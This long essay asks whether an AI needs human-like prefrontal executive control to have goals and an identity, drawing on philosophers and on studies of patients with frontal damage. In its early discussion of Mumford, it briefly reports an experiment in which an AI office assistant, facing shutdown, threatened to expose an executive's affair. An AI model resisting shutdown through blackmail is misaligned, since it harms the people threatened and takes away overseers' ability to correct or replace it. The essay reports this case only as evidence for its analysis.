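# Does a machine need human-like executive control to have goals and an identity?

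## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe in mammals, lies behind the forehead in humans. People rely on it heavily for executive control, which keeps behaviour on a chosen goal by holding the goal in mind, suppressing habitual responses, switching tasks and checking results. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to act as an assistant or agent. Its designers do not build a copy of the prefrontal cortex into it. Some scientists argue that because current AI systems lack anything comparable, they have no goals or identity of their own.

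Mumford (2026), a mathematician who has also worked on computer vision, gives one of the plainest versions of the claim in *AIs and Humans with Agency*. He describes today's smart devices and language models as "missing the frontal brain lobe" and says that they lack agency, by which he means the power to act in the real world. In humans, the frontal lobe handles movement and planning, with planning in its prefrontal part. The analogy rests on the idea that devices and language models supply what someone has requested and start nothing themselves.

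His evidence for the human half of the comparison comes from child development. At around four or five, children begin to grasp that other people have minds, to remember sequences of events from their own past and to imagine future ones. The ability to make complex plans, with sub-plans and fallbacks, develops fully only in adolescence. Myelin, the insulation that long nerve fibres need to work properly, forms rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence, mostly on tracts that link sensory areas to the frontal lobe. The match in timing is suggestive, but much else about a child changes in those years, so timing alone cannot show that the frontal lobe is the cause. Studies of people with frontal lobe damage are a better test.

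Mumford does not think the lack is permanent. He proposes a design in which one central language model serves many agents, each working in its own setting and choosing its actions with what he calls "computer analogs of frontal cortex". He names the design after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu myth. He doubts that deep learning is the right tool for forming plans and suggests JEPA might do better. JEPA is Yann LeCun's design for a network that learns to predict how a compressed description of a scene will change when an agent acts.

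To show what goes wrong in the meantime, he retells two experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. In one, an AI office assistant whose goal was to further a company's aims found emails about the chief executive's affair, learned that it was going to be shut down, and threatened to reveal the affair. In the other, an AI running an office vending machine mistook an employee's joke request for a tungsten cube for a sign of wide demand, ordered a supply, and emptied its account when the cubes didn't sell. These cases don't fit the diagnosis of a missing frontal lobe as well as one might expect. The assistant held on to its goal too firmly, and the vending machine AI misjudged its customers. Mumford blames narrow goals pursued without social understanding, but a system could lack social understanding and still have plenty of executive control.

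The University of Florida philosopher Buckner comes closer to the claim about goals and identity in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. According to Buckner, "pure" language models, which are trained only to predict missing pieces of text, have no executive function to stabilise plans of several steps and no autobiographical memory that lasts from one session to the next. They also pursue no long-term goals and show no stable personality or identity. A chatbot can reply angrily to an insult, but if someone deletes the insult from the text it is working from, no trace of the anger remains. If a user repeatedly tells it that its opinion is wrong, it will often swing back and forth between incompatible positions.

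Buckner limits this description to early language models like GPT-3 and BERT, and accepts that it may not fit later modifications. Like Mumford, he expects builders to supply what is missing, in his case by using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system with other parts for memory, imagination and so on. So neither of them holds that a machine could never have goals.

### The argument in steps

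Neither author sets out the whole inference from a missing prefrontal cortex to missing goals and identity. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. In humans, goals and identity depend on the prefrontal cortex.
2. Any system that has goals and an identity needs such a structure.
3. Current AI systems have no such structure.
4. So current AI systems have neither goals nor an identity.

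If steps 2 and 3 are true, step 4 follows. Step 1 is offered as evidence for step 2, but it covers only one species. Humans depend on lungs for oxygen, but that doesn't show that animals without lungs take in no oxygen. Fish use gills, which are a functional analogue of lungs, meaning a structure that does the same work without sharing the anatomy or the evolutionary origin. An earthworm has neither lungs nor gills and takes in oxygen through its skin.

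The same range of cases is open for executive control, and the phrase "such a structure" can cover any of it:

- **The same anatomy.** The system needs a prefrontal cortex or something built very like one, as if only lungs would do.
- **A dedicated module.** The system needs a separate part whose job is executive control, whatever its material. Gills would pass.
- **The same function by any means.** Something in the system has to do the job, even if the work is spread through the whole. Skin would pass too.

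On the anatomical reading, step 3 is obviously true, but step 2 has little support beyond the human case, and few people who know the field defend it. Mumford starts from the vision scientist David Marr's view that brains and machines face the same computational problems, which either silicon or brain tissue can solve.

On the functional reading, step 2 becomes quite plausible, at least for goals that have to last, because it is hard to see how a system is still pursuing a goal if nothing in it keeps its behaviour on that goal. The weak point is then step 3, which becomes a claim about what happens inside a trained network. The absence of a box marked "control" from an engineer's diagram is not enough to settle that claim.

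The modular reading leaves both steps open to dispute. Mumford and Buckner both want to add parts to the language model, which suggests that they see separate parts as at least a good way to get agency. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay for neuroscientists, predicts that simply combining modules for perception, planning and action will disappoint, as a similar approach did in computer vision. Researchers there spent decades on separate tricks for edges, shading and motion, but the assembled pieces never made a robust vision system. Even if the essay is right that modules are not enough for agency, they may still be necessary.

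The argument fails if we read step 3 anatomically, which makes it easy to defend, and step 2 functionally, which makes it plausible. Each step then looks true, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Executive control and its components

Psychologists define executive functions separately from brain anatomy. *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Friedman and Miyake, 2016) defines them as high-level processes that control lower-level ones in the service of goal-directed behaviour, and says only that researchers often associate these processes with the frontal lobes. Clinical evidence supports this caution. *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000) notes that some patients with frontal damage have no trouble with the usual tests of executive function, while some patients with damage elsewhere do very badly on them.

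The same study is the source of the most common list of components. The researchers gave 137 college students a battery of fairly simple tasks and looked for what the tasks had in common statistically. They tested for three functions:

- **Shifting** is moving back and forth between tasks or ways of treating the same material, such as adding 3 to each number in a list and then subtracting 3.
- **Updating** is monitoring what working memory holds and replacing items that no longer matter.
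- **Inhibition** is holding back a strong habitual response.

People who did well on one of these tended to do well on the others, but the correlations were only moderate, and a model that kept the functions separate fitted the scores better than one that merged them. So "executive control" refers to several related abilities, and a system might have some of them and lack others. The more complex tests also drew on different abilities. A card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning depended mostly on shifting, while a puzzle of moving discs between pegs depended mostly on inhibition. Performance on a test of doing two things at once was not related to any of the three.

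Miyake and colleagues also describe the task impurity problem. Executive functions operate on other abilities, such as language or vision, so every test of them measures those abilities too. A person can fail because of poor eyesight or a weak vocabulary. A low score on a single test therefore does not show that executive control is missing. This is especially true of a machine whose other abilities differ so much from a student's.

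### The Stroop task and the bias account

Inhibition is easiest to see in the Stroop task, which dates from 1935. A person sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. The right answer is "red", but reading is such a well-practised habit that "green" comes to mind first. People take longer and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. The ink colour interferes much less when they have to read the word instead. By 2026, researchers had also given the task to language models.

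*An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) gives the most influential explanation of how the brain overrides a habit to pursue a goal. In this account, pathways in the brain compete for control of behaviour, and the one with the strongest support wins. The prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal. This pattern sends signals to other regions to support the pathways that serve the goal, so a weak but appropriate response can beat a strong habit.

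Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reading pathway has a strength of 2.0, the colour-naming pathway has a strength of 1.0, and the stronger pathway determines the answer. With no goal signal, reading wins and the person says "green". The goal of naming colours strengthens the colour-naming pathway, which wins if the signal adds more than 1.0. A signal of 1.5 raises that pathway to 2.5, so the person says "red". A signal of 0.5 raises it only to 1.5, so the person still says "green".

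The person with a signal of 0.5 has a goal and the machinery to apply it, yet gives the same wrong answer as someone with no signal. Practice matters too. If long training raised colour naming to 2.2, the person would give the right answer without any help from the goal.

The 1990 computer model that Miller and Cohen use as an illustration works along these lines, in more detail. It has one set of units for words and another for colours, each connected through intermediate units to the possible answers. Two control units can give extra input to one pathway or the other. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* explains that the pathways differ in strength simply because the network received more training on one task than the other.

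Miller and Cohen stress that the route from stimulus to response does not run through the prefrontal cortex. They compare the cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the points when two trains need the same track but carries no freight. This fits a well-known pattern in patients with frontal damage, who can often perform every part of a familiar activity but fail to put the parts together. One patient making coffee stirred it before adding the cream.

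Miller and Cohen illustrate the same conflict with a visitor to England crossing the street. The visitor has a strong habit of looking left, and looks right only while the knowledge of being in England stays active. A controller therefore has to keep its goal despite distraction but drop it when circumstances change. It also needs access to many kinds of information and the ability to learn new goals. They add that it must do all this without a further controller inside it, a little person in the head who makes the real decisions.

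They think the prefrontal cortex meets these demands because of its wide connections and its sustained activity. But the demands specify only what a structure must do, so another structure could in principle meet them. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) built an artificial agent that does so on a small scale. (This is Kevin Miller, not the co-author of the 2001 theory.) The agent consists of two neural networks with the same design and the same inputs. One, the control network, learns to earn as much reward as possible. The other learns to imitate it, under a penalty on complexity that pushes it towards simple habits. The control network also incurs a penalty whenever it departs from the habit, so it overrides the habit only where doing so earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

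This agent learned to go to either of two places according to a cue, which indicated one place more often than the other. The intact agent reached both. After its control network was removed, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the place cued more often, much as patients with damage to one prefrontal region drift towards familiar destinations. On a Stroop task, the habit network came to respond only to the written word.

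This shows that the function can exist, and can break in a recognisable way, without the anatomy. Both networks had the same design, so the division of labour came from the training objectives. But Moskovitz and colleagues built the system with two networks from the start. The result counts against the anatomical reading, but it is weak evidence on whether a controller can arise in a system with no separate place for one.

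### Goals and identity

In the Stroop task, the experimenter chooses the goal, which matters because "having a goal" can mean at least three things.

An **assigned goal** is one someone else set and the system pursues. A **maintained goal** is one that keeps guiding behaviour over time and despite distraction. A **self-directed goal** is one the system selected itself, or would keep after reflecting on it. A courier who sets off for an address on a dispatcher's list has an assigned goal. If she is still heading there after a road closure and two phone calls, the goal is also maintained. If she reflects on her life and decides she wants to deliver parcels, it is also self-directed.

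The bias account explains how a brain maintains a goal. It explains much less about where goals come from, only that rewards strengthen the patterns that led to success. Evidence from Stroop-like tasks is therefore mainly about maintaining goals, and it cannot show on its own that machines lack self-directed goals.

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, holds that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but only ones that others have imposed. In his view, only living things so far have purposes of their own. He makes this distinction without appealing to the brain. He thinks this could change, because what gives an organism its own purposes is not specific to biology, and he sees tiny hints that AI systems are starting to develop their own in the same way. If he is right, step 4 of the argument is too strong as stated, though a version restricted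 to self-directed goals could still be true. Philosophers disagree about what else such goals require.

"Identity" is just as ambiguous. It can mean being the same individual over time, having a stable character, or having a conception of oneself that guides action. A person can have the first without either of the others. A baby is the same individual as the adult she becomes, even though she has no conception of herself yet, and a person's character can change a good deal without anyone thinking she is a different person.

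Buckner's complaint about shifting opinions concerns stable character, while Mumford's discussion is closer to self-conception. Mumford borrows the psychologist William James's distinction between the "I-self", the infant's world of its own needs and sensations, and the "me-self", which appears when children begin to see themselves as others see them. He links inward reflection to the default mode network, a set of connected brain areas that is active when people think about their past, future or relationships. He counts the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, among the network's four main components. The other three are outside the prefrontal cortex, so on his account the brain areas used for thinking about oneself extend well beyond it.

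### What a language model does, and what a harness adds

A language model takes in text, broken into words and pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Nearly all current language models use a neural network design called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, weighs earlier parts of the input when computing the next step and can work as a kind of gate on what influences the output. It is not the same as human attention.

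The context window is the text that the network can take into account at one time. It usually begins with a system prompt, in which the company deploying the model sets out how it should behave, and it also holds the conversation so far. A goal that appears in this text can influence each new word. If the goal drops out of the text and nothing else has preserved it, only the dispositions left by training can guide the model. This is why deleting the insult in Buckner's example removes its effect.

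An agent harness is ordinary software around the model. It gives the model tools, such as web search or code execution, and adds the results to the context window. It can save notes in memory files and retrieve them later, and it calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished or it reaches a limit. Mumford reproduces a simple scheme of this kind from Anthropic, with search, tools and memory attached to a language model.

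The harness complicates step 3 of the argument because "current AI systems" may refer to the model alone or to the model together with the software around it. Suppose a harness writes the goal to a file and includes it in the model's input at every turn. Code outside the network then helps maintain the goal. This makes no difference on the anatomical reading, but on the functional reading it contributes to executive control. The contribution is limited because the model still has to act on the goal when a stronger habit favors a different action.

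## Philosophical arguments about whether goals and identity need a controller

The argument's second step is that any system with goals and an identity needs a structure like the prefrontal cortex. Brain scans alone can't establish this, because it is partly a claim about what goals and identity are. The best philosophical support for it comes from Harry Frankfurt, Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard. Each describes a way agents control their own motives or behaviour, and holds that something important about agency depends on that control. None of them bases his or her theory on facts about the brain.

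### Desires about desires, plans and self-government

In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt distinguished persons from creatures he called wantons. Both have ordinary desires, such as for food, sleep or a drug. A person also has desires about those desires and wants to act on particular ones, while a wanton doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and fights it as hard as he can but always gives in. Another addict might take the same drug just as often and have no view about whether he should want it. Frankfurt counts only the unwilling addict as a person.

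This supports the argument less than it seems to. The unwilling addict always fails to control his desire for the drug, so Frankfurt denies that he has free will. But Frankfurt still counts him as a person, because he has a desire about which of his desires should move him to act. A person in Frankfurt's sense therefore has to represent his own desires and side with some of them, but he doesn't have to be able to act on those. The theory also doesn't require a separate part of the mind, since the same mechanism that produces a desire for a drug could in principle produce a desire not to want it.

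Real addicts are rarely as helpless as the one in this example, though it still works as a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes evidence that addicts refrain from using drugs when a police officer is standing beside them, and that many will give up a drug for a fairly small reward.

In Bratman's account, a plan is more than a strong desire because it limits what the agent goes on to consider. Suppose someone decides on Monday to take a train to Leeds on Friday. She now has to find out about tickets, and she turns down a dinner at home on Friday evening. She can change her mind if the trains stop running, but she doesn't reopen the question whenever something more pleasant comes up. Bratman argues that plans like this also help make her one agent over time, because Monday's decision guides what she does on Friday.

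A planner has to store a commitment, screen out options that conflict with it and resist reconsidering it without good reason. These jobs are close to what psychologists mean by executive control. Bratman defines plans by these jobs, so it doesn't matter what does them. A diary could store the commitment, as long as its owner reads it and acts on it.

Korsgaard makes the boldest claim, that people make themselves into agents by governing what they do. When a person acts, the movement has to come from her as a whole, not just from an impulse inside her. She achieves this by acting on principles she can accept as reasons, and in doing so she gives herself an identity. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* draws on Korsgaard for the idea that acting for reasons may require an agent to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. That takes a good deal of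 metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

Korsgaard's theory does not need a separate controller. She rejects the picture of reason as a force that fights the passions and sometimes wins, because if one part of the mind merely overpowered the rest, the action would belong to that part. She instead compares the mind to a city with a constitution. Officials have their own roles, but when they follow the constitution, the decision is the city's. Similarly, a mind could have a part whose job is to decide, but the action is the agent's own because of how the whole mind is organised.

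Together, these theories make a strong case that some kind of control matters. If the latest input always determined which motive a system acted on, the system would have no view about its own motives, couldn't hold to a plan against a tempting alternative, and would never act in a way that expressed a choice by the whole system. It might still be useful, but it would be hard to say what it wanted beyond what it was doing at the moment. Buckner's chatbot, which switches opinions under pressure from the user, seems much like this.

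These arguments support the need for a control function, and only for some kinds of goal and identity. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and his wantons have goals. Korsgaard accepts that other animals act on principles supplied by instinct. If these philosophers are right, a system without the relevant control may lack self-directed goals, an identity that lasts through its plans, or a conception of itself, but it could still have goals.

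### Responsibility and the prefrontal cortex

In the preface to *Responsible Brains*, Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan (2018) say that one could point to a place in the brain, or a network of places, as "the seat of human responsibility". In a post also titled *Responsible Brains* (2019), on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, they write that a person needs a "minimal working set" of executive functions, such as planning, inhibition and task switching, to be responsible for an action. Someone who lacks this set is not fully responsible. These functions allow people to recognise moral and legal reasons and act on them.

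The theory also covers negligence. A parent who fails to watch a small child at the beach is to blame because certain executive processes should have been at work and weren't. Hirstein (2021), in *Neuroscience and Normativity*, also links these processes to identity. He holds that they produce a person's sense of self and that people refer to them when they say "I", as in "I planned the murder".

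The law professor Stephen Morse argues in *Is Executive Function The Universal Acid?* (2020) that neuroscience currently contributes "almost nothing" to the psychological explanations that questions of responsibility require. Researchers can interpret brain activity only by relating it to psychology they already understand. For Morse, responsibility depends on whether the person was capable of acting rationally at the time. In a talk covered by the student newspaper The Dartmouth in *Rationality required for responsibility prof says* (2009), he said that if someone was reasonably rational when he committed the crime, "I don't care what your brain looks like".

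Hirstein replies that behaviour is only evidence of a guilty mind, which itself consists of events in the brain. He imagines a man whose orbitofrontal cortex, the region above the eye sockets, has just been damaged by a stroke. The man hasn't moved since, but a neurologist can already tell that he will have trouble restraining himself.

Hirstein is right that a capacity is different from the evidence for it. But the neurologist can predict this only because earlier patients with similar damage behaved in certain ways, which supports Morse's point about how we come to know such things. We have no comparable record for a machine built on a different plan, so an engineer who finds that it lacks a human-like part can predict much less from that than the neurologist can from the stroke.

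Morse and Hirstein also disagree about Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who killed his mother-in-law while apparently asleep and was acquitted. Morse treats him as a sleepwalker and notes that he attended to his surroundings and carried out a series of intricate steps, which looks like executive functioning. Hirstein thinks Parks had REM behaviour disorder, in which people act out their dreams, and says that executive processes are inactive during dreams. He argues that an ordinary sleepwalker can make a sandwich because it is routine, but a person acting out a dream can behave more flexibly and more dangerously.

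If Hirstein is right about Parks, his own example shows that fairly complex and apparently goal-directed behaviour can occur without executive control. Parks would have had a goal in some minimal sense, but no responsibility for pursuing it. This is only one case, though, and the diagnosis is a philosopher's judgment made long afterwards.

Coppola (2021), in *We are More Than our Executive Functions*, also criticizes the theory, for leaving out emotion. Hirstein, Sifferd and Fagan hold that a psychopath who feels no guilt or empathy can still be responsible if his executive functions are intact. Coppola thinks responsibility depends partly on the ability to appreciate what hurting someone means and to respond to that. She also objects to their account of legal insanity, because she doubts that a finding of executive dysfunction can settle the legal questions a court must decide, such as whether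 a defendant knew that his act was wrong.

Hirstein concedes that the book neglects the emotions, except to say that executive processes regulate them. Coppola's objection suggests that executive control is not enough for responsibility, though it could still be necessary.

The thesis could be about anatomy or function. Coppola reads the book as placing responsibility in the prefrontal cortex, and the preface encourages that reading. Hirstein's later paper gives some support to each reading. He says that the human mental requirements for responsibility are "made of" executive processes, much as water is H2O. Nothing without H2O is water, so the comparison might suggest that only beings with our sort of brain process could be responsible. But he limits the claim to humans, and he allows that we might want to hold rational aliens or autonomous robots responsible even if they had no conscious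 states.

He uses robots to argue that consciousness isn't essential, but he doesn't say they could do without executive processes, which he considers far more important. Since a robot has no cortex, he can't consistently hold that executive processes need one. The most defensible version of his thesis is that responsibility requires executive processes, whatever carries them out, and that in humans the cortex does so.

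Responsibility is a much stricter standard than having a goal. Hirstein says that we don't hold lions and tigers responsible for killing people because they can't plan, pay attention or restrain themselves as we can. But a tiger stalking a deer still has a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an AI agent that plays the Atari game Space Invaders. The agent adjusts its moves flexibly to reach its aim, but it would be odd to praise it for saving the Earth's cities. It has the aim of winning even though it has no projects that unfold over years, no moral sense and no way to criticise its own aim.

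Some philosophers go further and require responsible agents to be the source of their own aims. An agent's present aims would then have to come from its earlier choices, the aims behind those choices from still earlier ones, and so on without end. Humans don't meet this requirement either, so it can't distinguish them from machines.

### Goals without a human-like controller

The main argument against the need for human-like executive control is multiple realisability, the idea that physically different things can have the same mental state or perform the same mental function. Hilary Putnam used it in the 1960s against the view that pain is a particular brain state. On that view, mammals, reptiles and octopuses could all feel pain only if their very different nervous systems shared that physical state. Putnam thought pain was much more likely to be a functional state, defined by how it relates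 to injury, behaviour and other mental states.

The same reasoning applies to executive control, and the two-network agent that Moskovitz and colleagues built is a small working example.

Multiple realisability is not a sufficient argument on its own. Even if many mechanisms could do a job, a given machine may contain none of them. The job may also be so demanding that all the working solutions are similar. Wings can be made of feathers, skin or aluminium, but they all have to push air downwards. Perhaps every controller has to keep a record of the goal that new input doesn't easily overwrite, which would constrain how machines work without requiring them to share human anatomy.

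Daniel Dennett's intentional stance sets no conditions on what is inside a system. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that we take this stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it will act rationally given its beliefs and desires. We could instead apply the laws of physics, or assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do.

According to Dennett, a machine really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour and no simpler method would do as well. A person playing chess against a computer, for example, can't calculate what every circuit will do, and knowing that the machine's purpose is to play chess doesn't tell her its next move. She can predict its moves better by asking whether it wants her bishop and whether it believes she will trade her queen.

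Frankish calls this a shallow theory because it treats beliefs and desires as patterns in what a whole system does, whereas deep theories treat them as particular states inside the system. On a shallow theory, a system's lack of a controller counts against its having goals only if it makes the system's behaviour too erratic to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Deep theorists will think this standard attributes goals too readily, and Ned Block has objected that a machine could produce all the right behaviour by looking up stored replies.

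Dung accepts Dennett's test for a minimal kind of goal but thinks there is more to agency than passing it. He describes agency along five dimensions, each of which a system can have to a different degree:

- **Goal-directedness** is aiming for certain states in many situations and keeping them up despite disturbance. Bacteria and chess programs have a minimal form, while a pocket calculator has none. A higher form involves working out what each action would lead to and how good the result would be.
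- **Autonomy** is acting without someone else's intervention and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy** is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning** is making decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.
- **Intentionality** is acting for reasons. For Dung, having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons is enough for this, and he leaves open whether there are other ways.

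A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, lacks efficacy but is otherwise fully an agent. ChatGPT acts only when someone prompts it, so in Dung's terms it lacks even minimal autonomy. But he thinks the best way to predict what a sufficiently complex language model will do is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately.

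These distinctions separate objections that are easy to confuse. Mumford's objection that language models start nothing themselves is about autonomy. A program that automatically ran a model every morning would partly answer it, but wouldn't make the model any better at sticking to a goal. Executive control is mainly relevant to planning, reflection and the higher form of goal-directedness.

Dung doesn't say how much of each dimension a system needs before it counts as having goals, so someone could accept his scheme and reserve the word "goals" for systems that score high. But under that scheme, a missing controller lowers a system's score on some dimensions, which doesn't show that the system has no goals at all.

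### Whether language models have desires and intentions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein use published research to check whether language models meet the conditions for belief and desire set by leading philosophical theories. They look for internal states that represent the world and for robust dispositions to act.

They find strong evidence of representation. In one study, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a separate program to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank, and the program's error rate was 1.7%.

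The evidence on action is more mixed. Some of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. When ChatGPT-4 had already played the proposer, it tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder. This is at least what one would expect from a player with some grasp of both roles.

Coding agents offer better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code in several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and believes certain things about the code.

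Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, and the agents keep no memory between sessions. Training, the system prompt and the user's instructions all influence behaviour, with no clear hierarchy among them. A small change in wording can also lead a model to behave very differently, and they consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

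A language model can seem to have different goals in different sessions, and there are two possible explanations. Each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have a single goal behind all the differences, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes. These explanations can't both be right, because only the second gives the model a stable goal. They also lead to different views of what an AI's identity would belong to.

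Goldstein and Levinstein leave it "genuinely open" whether language models have the dispositions that desires and intentions require. They are more hopeful about theories based on internal states with the right role, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model and still have much to discover there.

These worries bear on different kinds of goals. A goal set by a user is an assigned goal, like the courier's delivery, but it is still a goal. Starting every session afresh is a problem for being the same individual over time and for any goal that should outlast the session, though memory files can help with both. Instability threatens maintained goals, because an agent isn't really holding on to a goal if rephrasing a question can divert it. None of these worries depends on a missing part. The complaint that the system lacks a clear hierarchy comes closest to describing a missing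 controller, but it concerns how the system works, and someone would have to examine the system to see whether it is true.

Frankish gives a more definite answer, that language models do have beliefs. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the marriage of the novelist Balzac, and it replied that he had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then used this information sensibly, saying that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that we could predict these answers only by crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding took place. The belief wasn't perfectly stable, since the model said Paris on one of his trials, but by this standard language models have millions of beliefs.

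Frankish attributes only one basic desire to language models, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to produce a reply that would be cooperative in a human conversation. A person who gives advice usually wants to help, but Frankish sees no reason to say this of a language model. His reason is that when we take the intentional stance, we assign desires according to a system's needs, and a language model has none. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

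Frankish's diagnosis is nearly the reverse of Mumford's. He compares the human capacity for explicit reasoning in words to a penthouse built on more basic abilities that we share with other animals. He thinks language models have the penthouse without the lower floors, in that they already have the machinery for deliberate reasoning but lack the needs and practical skills that would give it a use. If so, an executive module would add to the machinery they already have without supplying those needs and skills.

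Frankish's account fits a chatbot better than it fits current agents. He credits people with many desires because their words belong to a much larger pattern of behaviour, most of which isn't talk. An agent that edits files and runs tests has the beginnings of such a pattern. "It wants the tests to pass" predicts its next step better than "it wants to chat". Whether it has needs of its own is a separate question, on which Frankish is close to Shea's view that AI systems so far have only the purposes others give them.

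### The premise the argument needs

The human case alone can't show that a machine without a prefrontal cortex has no goals or identity. The argument also requires its second premise, that nothing can have goals or an identity without such a structure. Who accepts that premise depends on what "such a structure" means.

If "human-like executive control" means control by prefrontal tissue, almost nobody in this debate thinks a machine needs it to have goals and an identity. Hirstein, for example, allows that robots could be responsible. John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, but even he allowed that a different material could produce one if it had the same causal powers as the brain. Birds are also a problem for the requirement, since they appear to manage executive control with a different brain region.

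If a controller means a separate module, the premise that goals and identity need one has little more support. Frankfurt's desires about desires and Bratman's plans don't require such a module, and Korsgaard's account depends on how the whole agent is organised.

If a "controller" is anything that does a controller's job, many philosophers can accept in some form that goals and identity need one. Bratman requires a controller for agency that extends over time, and Hirstein requires one for responsibility. Frankfurt requires only part of what a controller does, because his unwilling addict can't enforce what he wants. Dennett doesn't require a controller for having goals, though he could agree that something inside a reliably predictable system must explain why it is so predictable. The requirement is also much more plausible for self-directed and maintained goals than for the minimal goals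 of a chess program.

Even in this form, the premise leaves open whether anything in the machine performs the controller's function. A defender of the argument could treat the human case as evidence rather than proof. If every creature known to have lasting goals relied on the same kind of controller, and lost those goals when the controller failed, it would be reasonable to suspect that a machine without one has no lasting goals either. This is a fair argument, but it depends on what happens to people with prefrontal damage and on whether any animals have lasting goals without a prefrontal cortex.

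## What people lose when the prefrontal cortex is damaged

Most closely studied patients with severe damage to the prefrontal cortex still know what they are supposed to do, and often seem to want to do it, but they don't do it. This loss is narrower than we would expect from the first step of the argument, which is that human goals and identity depend on the prefrontal cortex. If they did, these patients should lose both.

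### Knowing the aim without acting on it

A patient with a frontal injury once missed a clinic appointment and turned up on a nearby golf course, unable to explain why. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* (Werner-Seidler, Dahm and colleagues, 2020) retells the story from the work of the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, who designed tests to bring out this kind of failure.

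Ordinary tests often miss the impairment caused by prefrontal damage. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people with prefrontal damage from head injuries. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests of frontal function. In most such tests, the examiner sets one short task at a time and decides when it starts and stops, and so does much of the work that executive control would otherwise do.

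In their Six Elements Test, patients have to do that work themselves. The test has three simple tasks, each in two versions. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a form that uses picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. Patients have to attempt all six parts, and they can't go straight from one version of a task to the other. The examiner tells them beforehand that they won't have time to finish everything, then gives no cue to move on. They have fifteen minutes, so a sensible plan is to spend about two and a half minutes on each part.

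The patients could say that they were meant to switch between tasks, but they were much less likely than healthy people to do it, and they broke the rules more often. Typically they stayed too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients couldn't reactivate an intention after a delay when nothing in front of them signalled it. For example, someone working through a page of sums can always see the next sum, but nothing on the page reminds them to stop.

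The same thing happened in a later test based on running a hotel, in which people had to divide fifteen minutes evenly among five jobs. Some patients kept alphabetizing a large pile of conference labels and neglected the other jobs, though they could state the overall goal before and after the test.

Brain scans of healthy people fit this account. Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, scanned twelve adults while they switched between four simple games. In some runs the players chose when to switch, and in others a researcher told them. Just before a switch, an area near the front of the right prefrontal cortex was more active when the players chose the timing. This is roughly where one would expect a difference if Shallice and Burgess are right, but the sample was small, and activity in an area doesn't show that the task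 depends on it.

### Goal neglect

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call such failures goal neglect, defined as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood and remembered". Clinicians had seen striking cases before. Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, recalls patients of the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria who were told to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it. Alan Baddeley described a patient who had scissors and string in front of him and was told not to cut yet. He cut the string anyway, and kept going while agreeing that he wasn't supposed to.

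Such moments are hard to study because they are rare and unpredictable, so Duncan's group developed a task that produces them more often. Each trial shows thirteen pairs of letters or numbers side by side on a screen, with a new pair every 0.4 seconds. The trial begins with the words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT, and the person reads out the letters on that side and ignores the numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means watching the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus means watching the left, so on some trials the person has to change sides. Some participants systematically ignored the sign, although they could recall what it meant both before and after the task (Roca, García and colleagues, 2018, *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*).

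Duncan and colleagues found that this was extremely common after frontal lesions. They also found it in some people with no brain damage, mainly those who scored low on general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. It occurred when the task was new, when people got little feedback on their errors, and when they had to handle several requirements at once.

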